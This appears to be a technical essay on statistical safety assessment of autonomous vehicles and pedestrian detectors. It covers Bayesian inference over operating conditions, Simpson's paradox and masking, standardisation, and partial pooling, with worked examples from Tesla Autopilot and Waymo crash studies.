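The operator may not know the new mix exactly either. The usual way to describe this uncertainty is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution from one share to several shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter per cell, a₁ to a_K, which act like counts of demands already seen. If their total is A, the mean share of cell k is m = a_k/A, with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)/(A + 1)). After n_k further demands in cell k, its parameter becomes a_k + n_k.

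Suppose the operator's only evidence is 100 random demands from the town, 20 of them in fog. The estimated share of fog is then 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points and a 95% range of about 13% to 28%. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in fog, moving across that range changes the overall miss rate by only 0.16 points. Raising the miss rate in fog from zero to 5.8% changes it by 1.2 points, so in this town uncertainty about that rate matters much more than uncertainty about the share of fog.

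### Popov's black-box and white-box inferences

Popov studies both kinds of uncertainty together, using the probability of an accident per mile of driving. What he calls *black-box* inference has one distribution for the overall accident rate, which the assessor updates with the total miles and total accidents. His *white-box* inference has a Dirichlet distribution for the mix and a separate Beta distribution for the accident rate in each condition. After some driving, the assessor:

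1. adds the miles driven in each condition to the Dirichlet parameters, whether or not there were accidents;
2. updates each condition's Beta distribution with the miles and accidents in that condition;
3. weights the conditions' rates by their shares and adds them up, averaging over the possible mixes.

Popov treats the rates and the mix as independent, so the mean overall rate is the sum of each condition's mean share times its mean rate. He derives the black-box prior from the white-box one, so both inferences start from the same distribution for the overall rate. Any later difference between them comes from the choice of inference model.

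In his example, which has five conditions, a car that drives 10% of its miles in the hardest condition and 40% in the easiest would average 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. If those two shares were swapped, it would average 3.9. The overall rates of two identical cars could therefore differ by almost 70%, and a comparison between two different systems could even make the worse one look better.

### A worse estimate after 500 miles without an accident

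Popov then imagines five cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident. The table shows the results, calculated from his stated distributions. Rates are mean accidents per 1,000 miles.

| Condition | Prior for the rate | Miles driven | Rate before | Rate after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 127 | 6.64 | 4.67 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 123 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 10% | 22.2% |
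| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 109 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 76 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 65 | 2.49 | 2.15 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Overall | | 500 | 2.29 | 2.45 | | |

The estimated rate falls in every condition, yet the overall estimate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. The cars drove about a quarter of their miles in the hardest condition, so its estimated share more than doubled. The overall estimate would have fallen to 1.95 with the old mix and the new rates, and risen to 3.06 with the new mix and the old rates. The accident-free miles therefore lowered the estimate by 15% to 20%, depending on the mix, but the shift toward harder conditions raised it by more. The black-box estimate falls to about 2.0 because it does not account for where the cars drove.

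Popov calls his examples contrived, and the accident rates are unrealistic. A rate of 2.29 per 1,000 miles is about 1,800 times the crash rate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for Waymo. But the effect would be larger with realistic rates, because the 500 miles would provide almost no information about the accident rates but would change the estimated mix just as much. The overall estimate would then rise by about a third.

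### Test miles as evidence about use

The more serious problem is that step 1 treats the 500 miles as a random sample of the miles the cars will drive in use. That is reasonable if customers were driving the cars. If testers chose the routes, they may have driven 127 miles in the hardest condition only because they wanted to try it. In that case, the assessor should leave the mix unchanged, which lowers the estimate to 1.95.

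Updating the mix of conditions from miles the developer chose can also make a car look much too safe. Suppose the developer drove all 500 miles in the easiest condition, again without an accident. Popov's procedure would raise that condition's share from 40% to 90% and cut the overall estimate from 2.29 to 1.19. The black-box estimate would be about 2.0, and the estimate with separate rates and an unchanged mix would be 2.16. Popov rightly warns that easy miles can make a black-box estimate misleading, but in this case they would lower the estimate from his procedure far more.

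The surprising result also depends on how little weight he gives the prior mix. Its parameters add up to 100, so 500 miles of driving easily outweigh it. If they had added up to more than about 370, in the same proportions, the overall estimate would have fallen. A developer with traffic counts and weather records would usually know the mix much better than they could from 100 miles of driving. The prior also put the hardest condition's share at 10%, give or take 3 points, but the cars drove 25% of their miles there. A gap that large is a reason for the assessor to check whether the test miles and the prior describe the same kind of driving.

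Pooling the miles would be fine if they were a random sample of use. The black-box estimate would be too low because its prior came from the old mix, in which hard conditions were rare.

Even in ordinary use, 500 miles of driving give less information about the mix of conditions than 500 independent draws would, because a car in fog now will probably still be in fog a mile later. Popov acknowledges this and suggests modelling how the car moves from one condition to the next. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) build such a model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. It has eight conditions, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is moving fast or slowly, and whether it is braking. They use recordings of human drivers to estimate how long a car stays in each condition and which one it enters next.

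Data soon run short here too. Of the 56 possible transitions between conditions, seven never occurred in the recordings and another four occurred at most four times. Popov and colleagues concede that if traffic conditions stay the same and there is enough driving to estimate the accident rate directly, their detailed model would give wider uncertainty intervals than a direct estimate from the same data. They consider the model useful for early design work and for predicting safety in a different environment.

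### Independence between the conditions' rates

In Popov's white-box inference, accident-free miles in one condition have no effect on the estimated rates in the others. He admits that this may be hard to justify, because a single fault could cause accidents in several conditions. Black-box inference makes the opposite assumption, in effect updating every condition's rate as if all the miles and accidents had occurred in that condition.

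*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) models correlated rates with a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions without changing any of them. Before any driving is observed, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 doubles the standard deviation of the overall rate, from 0.8 to 1.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. Assuming independence can therefore make a very high overall rate look less likely than it is.

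For the period after the 500 miles, he updates each condition separately and only then adds the correlation. In a full calculation, accident-free miles in one condition would also lower the estimated rates in the others. His results therefore don't show whether the overall estimate would still have risen if he had included the correlation from the start.

### The dispute over conservative Bayesian inference

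Popov also compares his results with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), taking the few beliefs it needs from the same prior distribution for the overall rate. The table shows the confidence he obtains in three claims after the 500 accident-free miles.

| Claim: accidents per 1,000 miles | Before driving | White-box | Black-box | CBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
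| At most 2 | 41.2% | 36.1% | 56.0% | 53.6% |
| At most 3 | 82.1% | 76.3% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

CBI gives more confidence than the white-box inference in every row, and Popov concludes that it doesn't guarantee conservative predictions.

But the last row can't be right. CBI's confidence is the lowest that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs would give. The black-box prior is one of those priors, so CBI's confidence can't exceed the black-box figure. The error arises because Popov's prior gives a probability of 82.1% to rates of at most 3, but his CBI calculation puts all of it at a rate of 1. The least favourable prior would put it at 3, which would leave CBI's confidence at 82.1%. The same correction lowers the figure in the middle row from 53.6% to 41.2%.

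The corrected figures are still higher than the white-box ones, but only because the white-box inference now uses a harder mix of conditions. At the old mix, the white-box confidence in a rate of at most 2 would be roughly 58%, well above CBI's 41.2%. The disagreement is therefore about the mix. This supports Salako and Muhammad's reply that CBI is conservative only relative to the assessor's statistical model and evidence.

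This reply doesn't resolve Popov's main objection, made in his 2026 keynote, that CBI seeks conservatism while starting from a "wrong" model. A worst case that leaves out a change of mix gives little assurance to passengers when the mix changes. Salako and Muhammad's example of a safety monitor avoids the problem by using only decisions from one narrow set of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day within a certain speed range, and assuming a stable operational profile within that set. The result applies only to those conditions, and an assessor would still need a mix of conditions to obtain an overall rate.

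Popov also considers two accidents in the 500 miles, one in each of the first two conditions. CBI's confidence in a rate of at most 2 then falls to 0.003%, largely because of the very low minimum he sets for the possible accident rate. His published black-box figure for this case, 56%, repeats the one for no accidents. Recalculating from his distributions gives just under 30% for the black-box inference and about 12% for the white-box one. Both are well below the 41.2% before driving, so the black-box inference responds to accidents more than his table implies, though CBI's figure is still far lower.

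### Evidence from another season

An assessor can sometimes allow for a new mix of conditions without estimating a rate for each one, if they have good reason to think the new mix is no harder than the one tested. Zhao and colleagues did this for a car moving to a second city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer.

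In one example, adverse situations make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. Under conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 such scenarios in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it can't remove the 10% doubt that the car is less safe in summer.

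Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues don't derive the 90% from the two shares of adverse situations, so the assessor has to defend it separately. The argument can't be used in the coastal town, because fog is 40 times as common there as in the test and the operator has no good reason to believe that the new mix is at least as easy as the tested one.

### Fleets with shared rates and separate mixes

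Once cars are in service, their owners choose which miles they drive, so each car's record is much better evidence about its own future mix of conditions. In Popov's fleet method, each car sends the manufacturer its miles and accidents in each condition. The manufacturer adds these up across the fleet, updates the accident rate for each condition and sends the rates back. Each car then weights the shared rates by its own mix.

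For two of the five cars, the table compares this method with one that uses only each car's own data. Car 1 drove 7 of its 100 miles in the hardest condition and car 3 drove 45. The figures again come from Popov's stated distributions.

| Case | Own data only | Fleet's rates, own mix |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, no accidents in the fleet | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| Car 3, no accidents in the fleet | 3.00 | 2.57 |
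| Car 1, after car 3 has two accidents | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Car 3, after its two accidents | 4.03 | 3.43 |

Without accidents, the estimate for the whole fleet is 2.45 per 1,000 miles. If the safety requirement were 2.5, the fleet would meet it on average, but car 3 would not. The manufacturer could then warn the owner of car 3 instead of recalling every car. After the two accidents, the fleet's data make car 3's estimate less extreme, because the other cars drove 175 miles in the same two conditions without an accident. The accidents also raise the estimate for car 1, whose own data don't include them.

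The manufacturer can also use the shared rates for a new region by combining them with a mix of conditions estimated from human-driven cars there. The operator of the pedestrian detector would learn little about the coastal town this way unless other cars had already driven in plenty of fog. Popov gives the similar example of moving a fleet from a moderate climate to the polar circle, where some conditions would have no data.

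Sharing rates makes sense only if each rate means the same thing for every car. If one car drives mostly in drizzle and another mostly in cloudbursts, a rate for rain doesn't mean the same thing for both. The cars must also identify their conditions correctly, or they will assign miles and accidents to the wrong ones. Popov looked for real data to try the method on, but the accident databases he examined in the United States, Britain and Germany weren't detailed enough, so all his evidence for it comes from the five imaginary cars.

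## When separate conditions and the total point in opposite directions

In Popov's example, the estimated accident rate fell in every condition but rose overall because the estimated mix of conditions had changed. A difference in mix can also distort a comparison of two systems. If one company tests pedestrian detector A mostly in fog and another tests detector B mostly in clear weather, A could have a lower error rate than B in each condition but a higher one overall.

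| Condition | A: misses / demands | A: miss rate | B: misses / demands | B: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 / 2,000 | 1.0% | 120 / 8,000 | 1.5% |
| Fog | 480 / 8,000 | 6.0% | 160 / 2,000 | 8.0% |
| Total | 500 / 10,000 | 5.0% | 280 / 10,000 | 2.8% |

A is better in both clear weather and fog, but worse in total. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that holds in every condition is reversed in the total.

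Fog accounts for 80% of A's demands and 20% of B's. With B's mix, A's total would have been 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 6.0% = 2.0%. The foggier mix therefore adds 3.0 percentage points to A's total, more than A's 0.8-point advantage over B when both have B's mix.

*Direct standardisation* removes this effect by weighting both detectors' rates with one common mix. For a service with 90% clear weather and 10% fog, the totals are:

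A: 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 6.0% = 1.5%

B: 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 8.0% = 2.15%

A would have the lower total error rate under any mix of conditions applied to both models, because it is better in both conditions. But its lead ranges from 0.5 points with no fog to 2 points with only fog, so the assessor should use the operational profile of the planned service.

### What a reversal requires

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, collect and prove conditions that rule a reversal in or out. With two detectors and two weather conditions, a reversal requires all of the following:

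1. Both detectors do worse in the same condition, here fog.
2. The detector with the lower rate in each condition has a larger share of its demands in fog.
3. Its miss rate in fog is higher than the other detector's miss rate in clear weather (here 6.0% against 1.5%).

The paper's formal version of the second condition has one sign the wrong way round, as its own numerical examples show.

Even when all three hold, the reversal occurs only if the two mixes differ enough. If 20% of B's demands are in fog, A's total is worse than B's only when more than 36% of A's demands are in fog. If A's testers added clear-weather demands at the same 1.0% miss rate, the reversal would disappear after about 12,200 of them, even though neither detector had changed.

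Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that a reversal can appear and disappear endlessly as data accumulate, though they don't show how often this happens in practice. They mention an analysis of early Covid-19 data in which Italy's overall fatality rate was higher than China's, but its rate in every age group was lower. They warn that later data might not show the same pattern.

### Better totals with a worse condition

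A total can also improve while one condition gets worse, which is called *masking*. Suppose an update to detector B cuts its miss rate in clear weather from 1.5% to 1.0% but raises it in fog from 8% to 10%. With 10% fog, the total falls from 2.15% to 1.9%. Masking can happen even if the mix stays the same, because the two miss rates move in opposite directions and the total can't move with both. Standardisation can't settle whether the update is an improvement, because that depends on the mix. The update reduces misses if fog makes up less than 20% of demands and increases them if it makes up more.

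Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found masking in three small language models from 2023 and 2024. They trained the models to avoid gender bias, using 3,847 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. They then tested them on questions about other attributes, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half of the questions contain enough information for a definite answer, and the rest are ambiguous, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

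Total accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. On questions about physical appearance, however, the total concealed a decline.

| Model | All questions | Enough information | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 88.8% → 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 57.6% → 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

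The training may have made the models more willing to give a definite answer, which helps only when the question supports one. The higher totals depend on the benchmark's even split between ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Llama's total accuracy would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous.

This is masking, although Paraschou and colleagues call it Simpson's paradox. Results on the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions, and the mix of questions hardly changed. Mistral's drop on ambiguous questions is smaller than it looks, because the percentages leave out answers in the wrong format. Counting those as wrong reduces the drop from 11 points to about 8. Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability, but those declines would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 30 comparisons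 of this kind.

### A finer split that reverses the result again

Splitting by weather put detector A ahead. Splitting the same demands by time of day as well could put B ahead again.

| Condition | A: misses / demands | A: miss rate | B: misses / demands | B: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 12 / 1,600 | 0.75% | 12 / 2,000 | 0.60% |
| Clear night | 8 / 400 | 2.0% | 108 / 6,000 | 1.8% |
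| Fog, day | 240 / 6,000 | 4.0% | 10 / 500 | 2.0% |
| Fog, night | 240 / 2,000 | 12% | 150 / 1,500 | 10% |

These counts add up to the ones in the first table, but B now has the lower miss rate in all four cells. A had looked better in each kind of weather because 76% of its demands were by day, while 75% of B's were at night. Dividing the night demands into lit and unlit streets could change the answer again. An assessor can't show that a partition is fine enough from its counts alone.

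Two detectors can simply be run on the same images. They then have the same mix under every partition, including those nobody has thought of, so no reversal can occur. Assigning demands to the detectors at random has the same effect on average, and *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) describes random assignment as the gold standard for this reason. Neither method is available for most crash statistics, because owners and companies choose where their cars drive.

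### Cards, patients and plants

Without random assignment, the assessor has to decide whether to trust the total or the separate conditions. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, showed that one can't decide this from the numbers alone. He imagined a pack of cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. Among the dirty cards, 67% of the red ones and 63% of the black ones were plain (not kings, queens or knaves). Among the clean cards, the figures were 86% and 83%. Red cards were more often plain in both groups, but in the whole pack 20 of the 26 cards of each colour were plain. Simpson considered the total the sensible answer, since a card's colour has nothing to do with whether it is plain.

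Simpson then gave the same counts new labels. Among men, 62% of treated patients survived, compared with 57% of untreated ones. Among women, the figures were 44% and 40%. When men and women were combined, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survived. Simpson wrote that the treatment could "hardly be rejected as valueless" when it helped both men and women. The difference in his example disappears in the total but does not reverse.

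Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, gave an example in which a treatment looks better in the total but worse for both men and women. Of 40 treated patients, 50% recovered, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. But treated patients recovered less often than untreated patients among both men (60% against 70%) and women (20% against 30%). Three-quarters of the treated patients were men, who recovered more often than women with or without the treatment. A doctor should therefore follow the separate results and advise against the treatment.

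In the second version, the same counts describe white and black varieties of a plant, with tall plants in place of men and a high yield in place of recovery. The white variety produces a high yield less often than the black among both tall and short plants, but it grows tall more often and produces a high yield more often overall. A farmer should plant the white variety, because its effect on height is part of what the farmer gets by choosing it.

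Lindley and Novick based the choice between the separate rates and the total on exchangeability. The assessor asks which earlier cases the new one resembles, given what is known about it. The doctor knows the next patient's sex, but the farmer planting a seed doesn't know how tall the plant will grow.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl used causes to choose between the separate results and the total. His *back-door criterion* uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To find the effect of installing A instead of B, the assessor should split the results by variables that the choice of detector doesn't affect and that together block every route linking that choice to the misses through a common cause. If a company installed A mainly on a foggy coast, for example, location influenced both the choice of detector and the number of misses. Splitting by fog blocks that route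 if the coast is harder only because of fog.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay object that someone has to supply the diagram, and nobody can be sure it includes every common cause. This is a serious problem for crash data, which often omit differences in drivers and traffic. They also point out that some reversals involve no causes, such as one about coloured poker chips in hats. That matters less here, since choosing between two detectors is a causal question. Whether to use the total or the separate conditions still depends on the question. An insurer who wants to know how many misses to expect from A on the foggy coast needs A's total there, while a buyer choosing between A and B needs a comparison in the same conditions.

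### Weather and chosen speed

Weather is a suitable condition for comparing detectors because it comes before the detector's response and does not depend on it. A car's speed, however, may depend on the driving program being tested. Suppose two driving programs, C and D, each meet the same 10,000 pedestrians near the road. C brakes slightly less well but slows down much more often.

| Speed | C: collisions / encounters | C: collision rate | D: collisions / encounters | D: collision rate |
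|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 24 / 8,000 | 0.30% | 4 / 2,000 | 0.20% |
| Fast | 30 / 2,000 | 1.5% | 96 / 8,000 | 1.2% |
| Total | 54 / 10,000 | 0.54% | 100 / 10,000 | 1.0% |

D has the lower collision rate at each speed, but C is the safer program because driving slowly near pedestrians is one of the ways C prevents collisions. Standardising both programs to the same mix of speeds would remove this advantage. With half the encounters at each speed, C would have a collision rate of 0.9% and D one of 0.7%.

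Whether a variable is a suitable condition depends on which system the assessor is judging. Speed is suitable for comparing two detectors if a separate program chooses it without using their output. Weather may be unsuitable for comparing services if a service decides when to stop running in fog, because comparing results only within fog would ignore the benefit of stopping.

Teng and Lin's algorithm searches for useful splits automatically. It first looks for groups in which treated and untreated people are similar, then for subgroups in which the treatment has opposite effects. It relies on the user to supply only suitable variables. If the user included chosen speed, the algorithm could not detect that it was a result of the driving program.

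### Reversals that arise by chance

The miss rates in each condition are estimates, so a reversal may not be real. If *a* and *b* are the two detectors' observed rates in cell k, *n* and *m* their numbers of demands, and w the cell's share in the common mix, the standard error of the standardised difference is

√( Σ w² [ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m ] ).

With 10% fog, detector A's lead over B is 0.65 points, with a standard error of 0.24 points and a 95% interval of 0.17 to 1.13. For clear weather alone, the interval runs from just below zero to 1.0 points, which is not quite enough to establish that A is better in both conditions. The evidence that A has the lower standardised error rate is therefore stronger than the evidence for a true reversal.

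The misleading total looks much more certain. A's total is 2.2 points worse than B's, about eight times its standard error of 0.27.

Suppose each test were a twentieth of the size, with 100 demands in the smaller cells and 400 in the larger ones. If the rates in the first table were the true ones, A would come out ahead in both conditions only about half the time, and chance would hide the reversal in the other tests. If the two detectors were equally good in each condition, A would still look better in both by luck in nearly a quarter of such tests. Its total would usually look worse because of the fog, so the assessor would see a reversal even though there was no real difference between the detectors.

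Like the normal formula for a single cell, this one breaks down when a cell has no failures. The assessor can avoid this by drawing many possible rates for each detector and cell from their Beta posteriors, calculating the standardised difference for each draw, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of those differences. If the mix is uncertain, each draw can also use a different mix.

Both systems need some data in every cell, a requirement Teng and Lin call overlap. If B had never been in fog, the assessor would have to assume B's rate in fog or restrict the comparison to clear weather.

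### Tesla's Autopilot by road type

Tesla's early safety reports compared crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) analysed the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than those using only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

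But drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways. In a study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of other miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour. A larger study that recorded ordinary drivers in their own cars found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

Tesla didn't publish separate crash rates for each type of road, so Goodall assumed that this ratio also applied to its cars, with and without Autopilot. In the first quarter of 2021, there were 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If r is the freeway rate, then

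0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9,

which gives about 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Weighting these rates by the general mix of 28% freeway and 72% other driving gives 38.6. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5. For that quarter, Autopilot's advantage falls from 51% to 22%.

The adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%. In two of the quarters, it reverses the comparison, making the crash rate higher with Autopilot.

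The remaining 10% depends heavily on the assumed ratio. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) calculated human crash rates for five urban areas and found that injury crashes were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways. With those ratios, Goodall's calculation gives anything from a 19% advantage for Autopilot to a 14% disadvantage. Most of the 43% probably came from the type of road, but the adjustment doesn't establish whether Autopilot itself reduced crashes.

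The ratio is even less reliable for more serious crashes. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deploys, but the study of ordinary drivers contained only about nine airbag crashes in 35 million miles. They were slightly more frequent on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26 elsewhere. With that ratio, Autopilot's advantage would be 47%. Goodall instead used all severe and police-reportable crashes, which gave him more than 200.

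Road type is only one of the differences. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when the risk of a crash is higher. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, but this rule may not fully correct for those switch-offs.

### Waymo by hour and weekday

Adjusting for when the driving happens increases the apparent safety advantage of Waymo's driverless taxis over human drivers, because the taxis do a larger share of their driving at dangerous times than most people do. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million Waymo miles with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They combined police records with traffic counts to estimate human crash rates for each part of the day. Between midnight and 4 a.m.,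 these rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays, and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends.

Human drivers driving in Waymo's mix of places and times would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population, depending on crash severity. Compared with this matched human rate, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, with an interval of 77% to 88%. Without this matching, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%.

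Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes in every period studied. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 90% lower overall, but the difference was significant in only three periods: midnight to 4 a.m. on both weekdays and weekends, and 8 p.m. to midnight on weekdays. The other periods had too few serious crashes for a firm comparison, even after 127 million miles.

Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. (Awan 2026, *Waymo research*). Human drivers are more likely to be drunk or tired at those hours, so the comparison is better evidence of how Waymo performs against the people who actually drive at night than of how it would perform against sober, rested drivers.

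Waymo employees wrote this study and the one on freeways and surface streets, so an independent comparison is a useful check.

### The insurance institute's comparison by city

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the insurance-institute study that found a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo. The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from several companies, and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This judgement was subjective, but it made the crashes more comparable with human drivers' police-reported crashes. They left freeways out of the human data because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

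The 68% figure compares totals with different mixes of cities. Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles, and it had the highest human crash rate, perhaps partly because Arizona's reporting requirement covers less costly crashes. The study's counts are detailed enough to correct for this, and the last column shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles in each city.

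| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 130.7 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38.4 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 20.7 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 191.8 |

With this correction, Waymo's crash rate is 67% lower, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference. Matching by year as well makes it 69% lower.

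Austin was the one city where Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', but one fewer crash would have made it 48% lower. The 95% interval for Austin runs from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high, so there is no real evidence that Waymo's underlying crash rate there is higher than human drivers', contrary to the total.

The study couldn't split crash rates by lighting, because neither set of mileage data included lighting. Waymo had 41% of its crashes in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo also did a greater share of its driving at night, which could explain the difference, and the study by hour and weekday suggests that it does.

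### Crash types and deaths

A car can have any type of crash on any mile, so the rates for each crash type, unlike those for each city or hour, have the same denominator and add up to the total. A car with a lower rate for every type must therefore have a lower total, and Simpson's paradox can't occur. But a car can have a lower total and still have a higher rate for one type. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues looked for such differences by dividing crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

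Teoh and colleagues had enough data for the common crash types. Waymo's cars had 61% fewer intersection and other angle crashes than human drivers, based on 23 crashes. They were 91% less likely per mile to run into the back of another car, based on only two crashes. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent, but there were only three, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many. Waymo's cars had one crash with a pedestrian and one with a motorcyclist.

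The mix of crash types also differs between fatal crashes and crashes overall. In the study of freeways and surface streets, rear-end crashes made up about half of the police-reported crashes involving human drivers on freeways, but only 9% to 23% of the fatal ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 6% to 12% of the reported crashes and 21% to 26% of the fatal ones. A system could greatly reduce the total number of crashes by avoiding rear-end crashes while doing little to prevent deaths.

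Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the institute studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a one in three chance of having none. On freeways, confirming a 25% reduction in fatal crashes would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles in a single urban area, and more if the data were split by hour, weather or crash type.

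## Whether the conditions are similar enough to share data

Partial pooling assumes that error rates are exchangeable across conditions, which is hard to defend for fog. Engineers know in advance that pedestrians are harder to see in fog than in clear weather, but a model that treats both error rates as draws from one distribution doesn't account for this. The estimated error rate for difficult conditions is also likely to be too low, because shrinkage pulls estimates toward the overall mean most strongly where there is little data, and some rare conditions are also the hardest.

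The detector that Herd and colleagues tested found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, a recall of 23%, compared with 65.3% overall. If an assessor shrinks the fog figure toward the overall one with a prior worth 10 demands, the estimate is (5 + 10 × 0.653)/(22 + 10) = 36%. With a prior worth 50 demands, it is (5 + 50 × 0.653)/(22 + 50) = 52%. The second estimate is more than twice the observed recall and lies above its 95% binomial interval of 8% to 45%.

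Estimating the prior's strength from the data may not prevent this. If the other conditions all have similar recall, the estimated prior will be strong and will pull the one exception toward the rest. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), who developed the *SureMap* method for estimating error rates in small groups of people, warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are and can make a model look fairer than it is.

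### Separate effects for weather and time of day

Supporters of partial pooling reply that the assessor should first adjust for what is known about each cell, and assume exchangeability only for what remains. For a miss rate p, the model is

log-odds(p) = baseline + weather effect + time effect + interaction.

All foggy cells share one weather effect, and all dawn cells share one time effect. Each cell also has its own *interaction*, which covers whatever its weather and time effects leave unexplained. The interactions have a common distribution centred on zero, so the model shrinks them toward zero in cells with little data. The assessor now has to believe only that nothing known in advance distinguishes one cell's interaction from another's, rather than that fog is like clear weather.

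Suppose a new test of the pedestrian detector gives these made-up results:

| Cell | Misses / demands | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 35 / 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Clear dawn | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Foggy day | 8 / 400 | 2.0% |
| Foggy dawn | 2 / 20 | 10% |

Dawn doubles the odds of a miss in clear weather, and fog multiplies them by about four during the day. If the two effects don't interact, the odds at foggy dawn should be about eight times those on a clear day, which gives a miss rate of 3.9%. A model can use data from foggy days to estimate the effect of fog and data from clear dawns to estimate the effect of dawn. It then shrinks the estimate for foggy dawn toward 3.9%, which is much more plausible than the pooled rate of 0.65%.

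This works only if there are other foggy cells. In the running example, fog is a single cell, so the only evidence about its effect is the same 50 demands without a miss. The assessor would need other information about fog, such as how far the camera can see or how earlier detectors performed in it. Kawano and colleagues note that a model using such information could estimate performance even in a condition with no test results, but they consider it an open question when those estimates are reliable.

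The assessor could instead restrict which cells share data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let results on Python tasks inform the estimate for C++ tasks, but keep coding separate from law. Similarly, foggy cells could share data only with each other. Clear-weather results would then have no influence on the estimates for foggy cells, but those cells would have much less data to share.

### When fog and low light compound each other

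Suppose the true miss rate at foggy dawn is 12%, perhaps because headlights reflect off the fog. The odds of a miss are then more than three times the odds expected from the separate effects of fog and dawn.

If the assessor leaves out the interaction, the 95% range for the miss rate at foggy dawn, estimated from the other three cells, is 1.5% to 10%, which excludes the true rate. If the model allows for interactions with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the range widens to 1.0% to 14%. An assessor should therefore keep the interaction in the model even when there is too little data to estimate it.

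After the 2 misses in 20 demands at foggy dawn, the best estimate is still too low at 5.9%, about half the true rate. With 24 misses in 200 demands, it would be 10.9%. A significance test would not help the assessor detect the interaction much earlier. The estimated interaction is only 1.1 standard errors from zero with 20 demands, and it would be 2.2 with 200.

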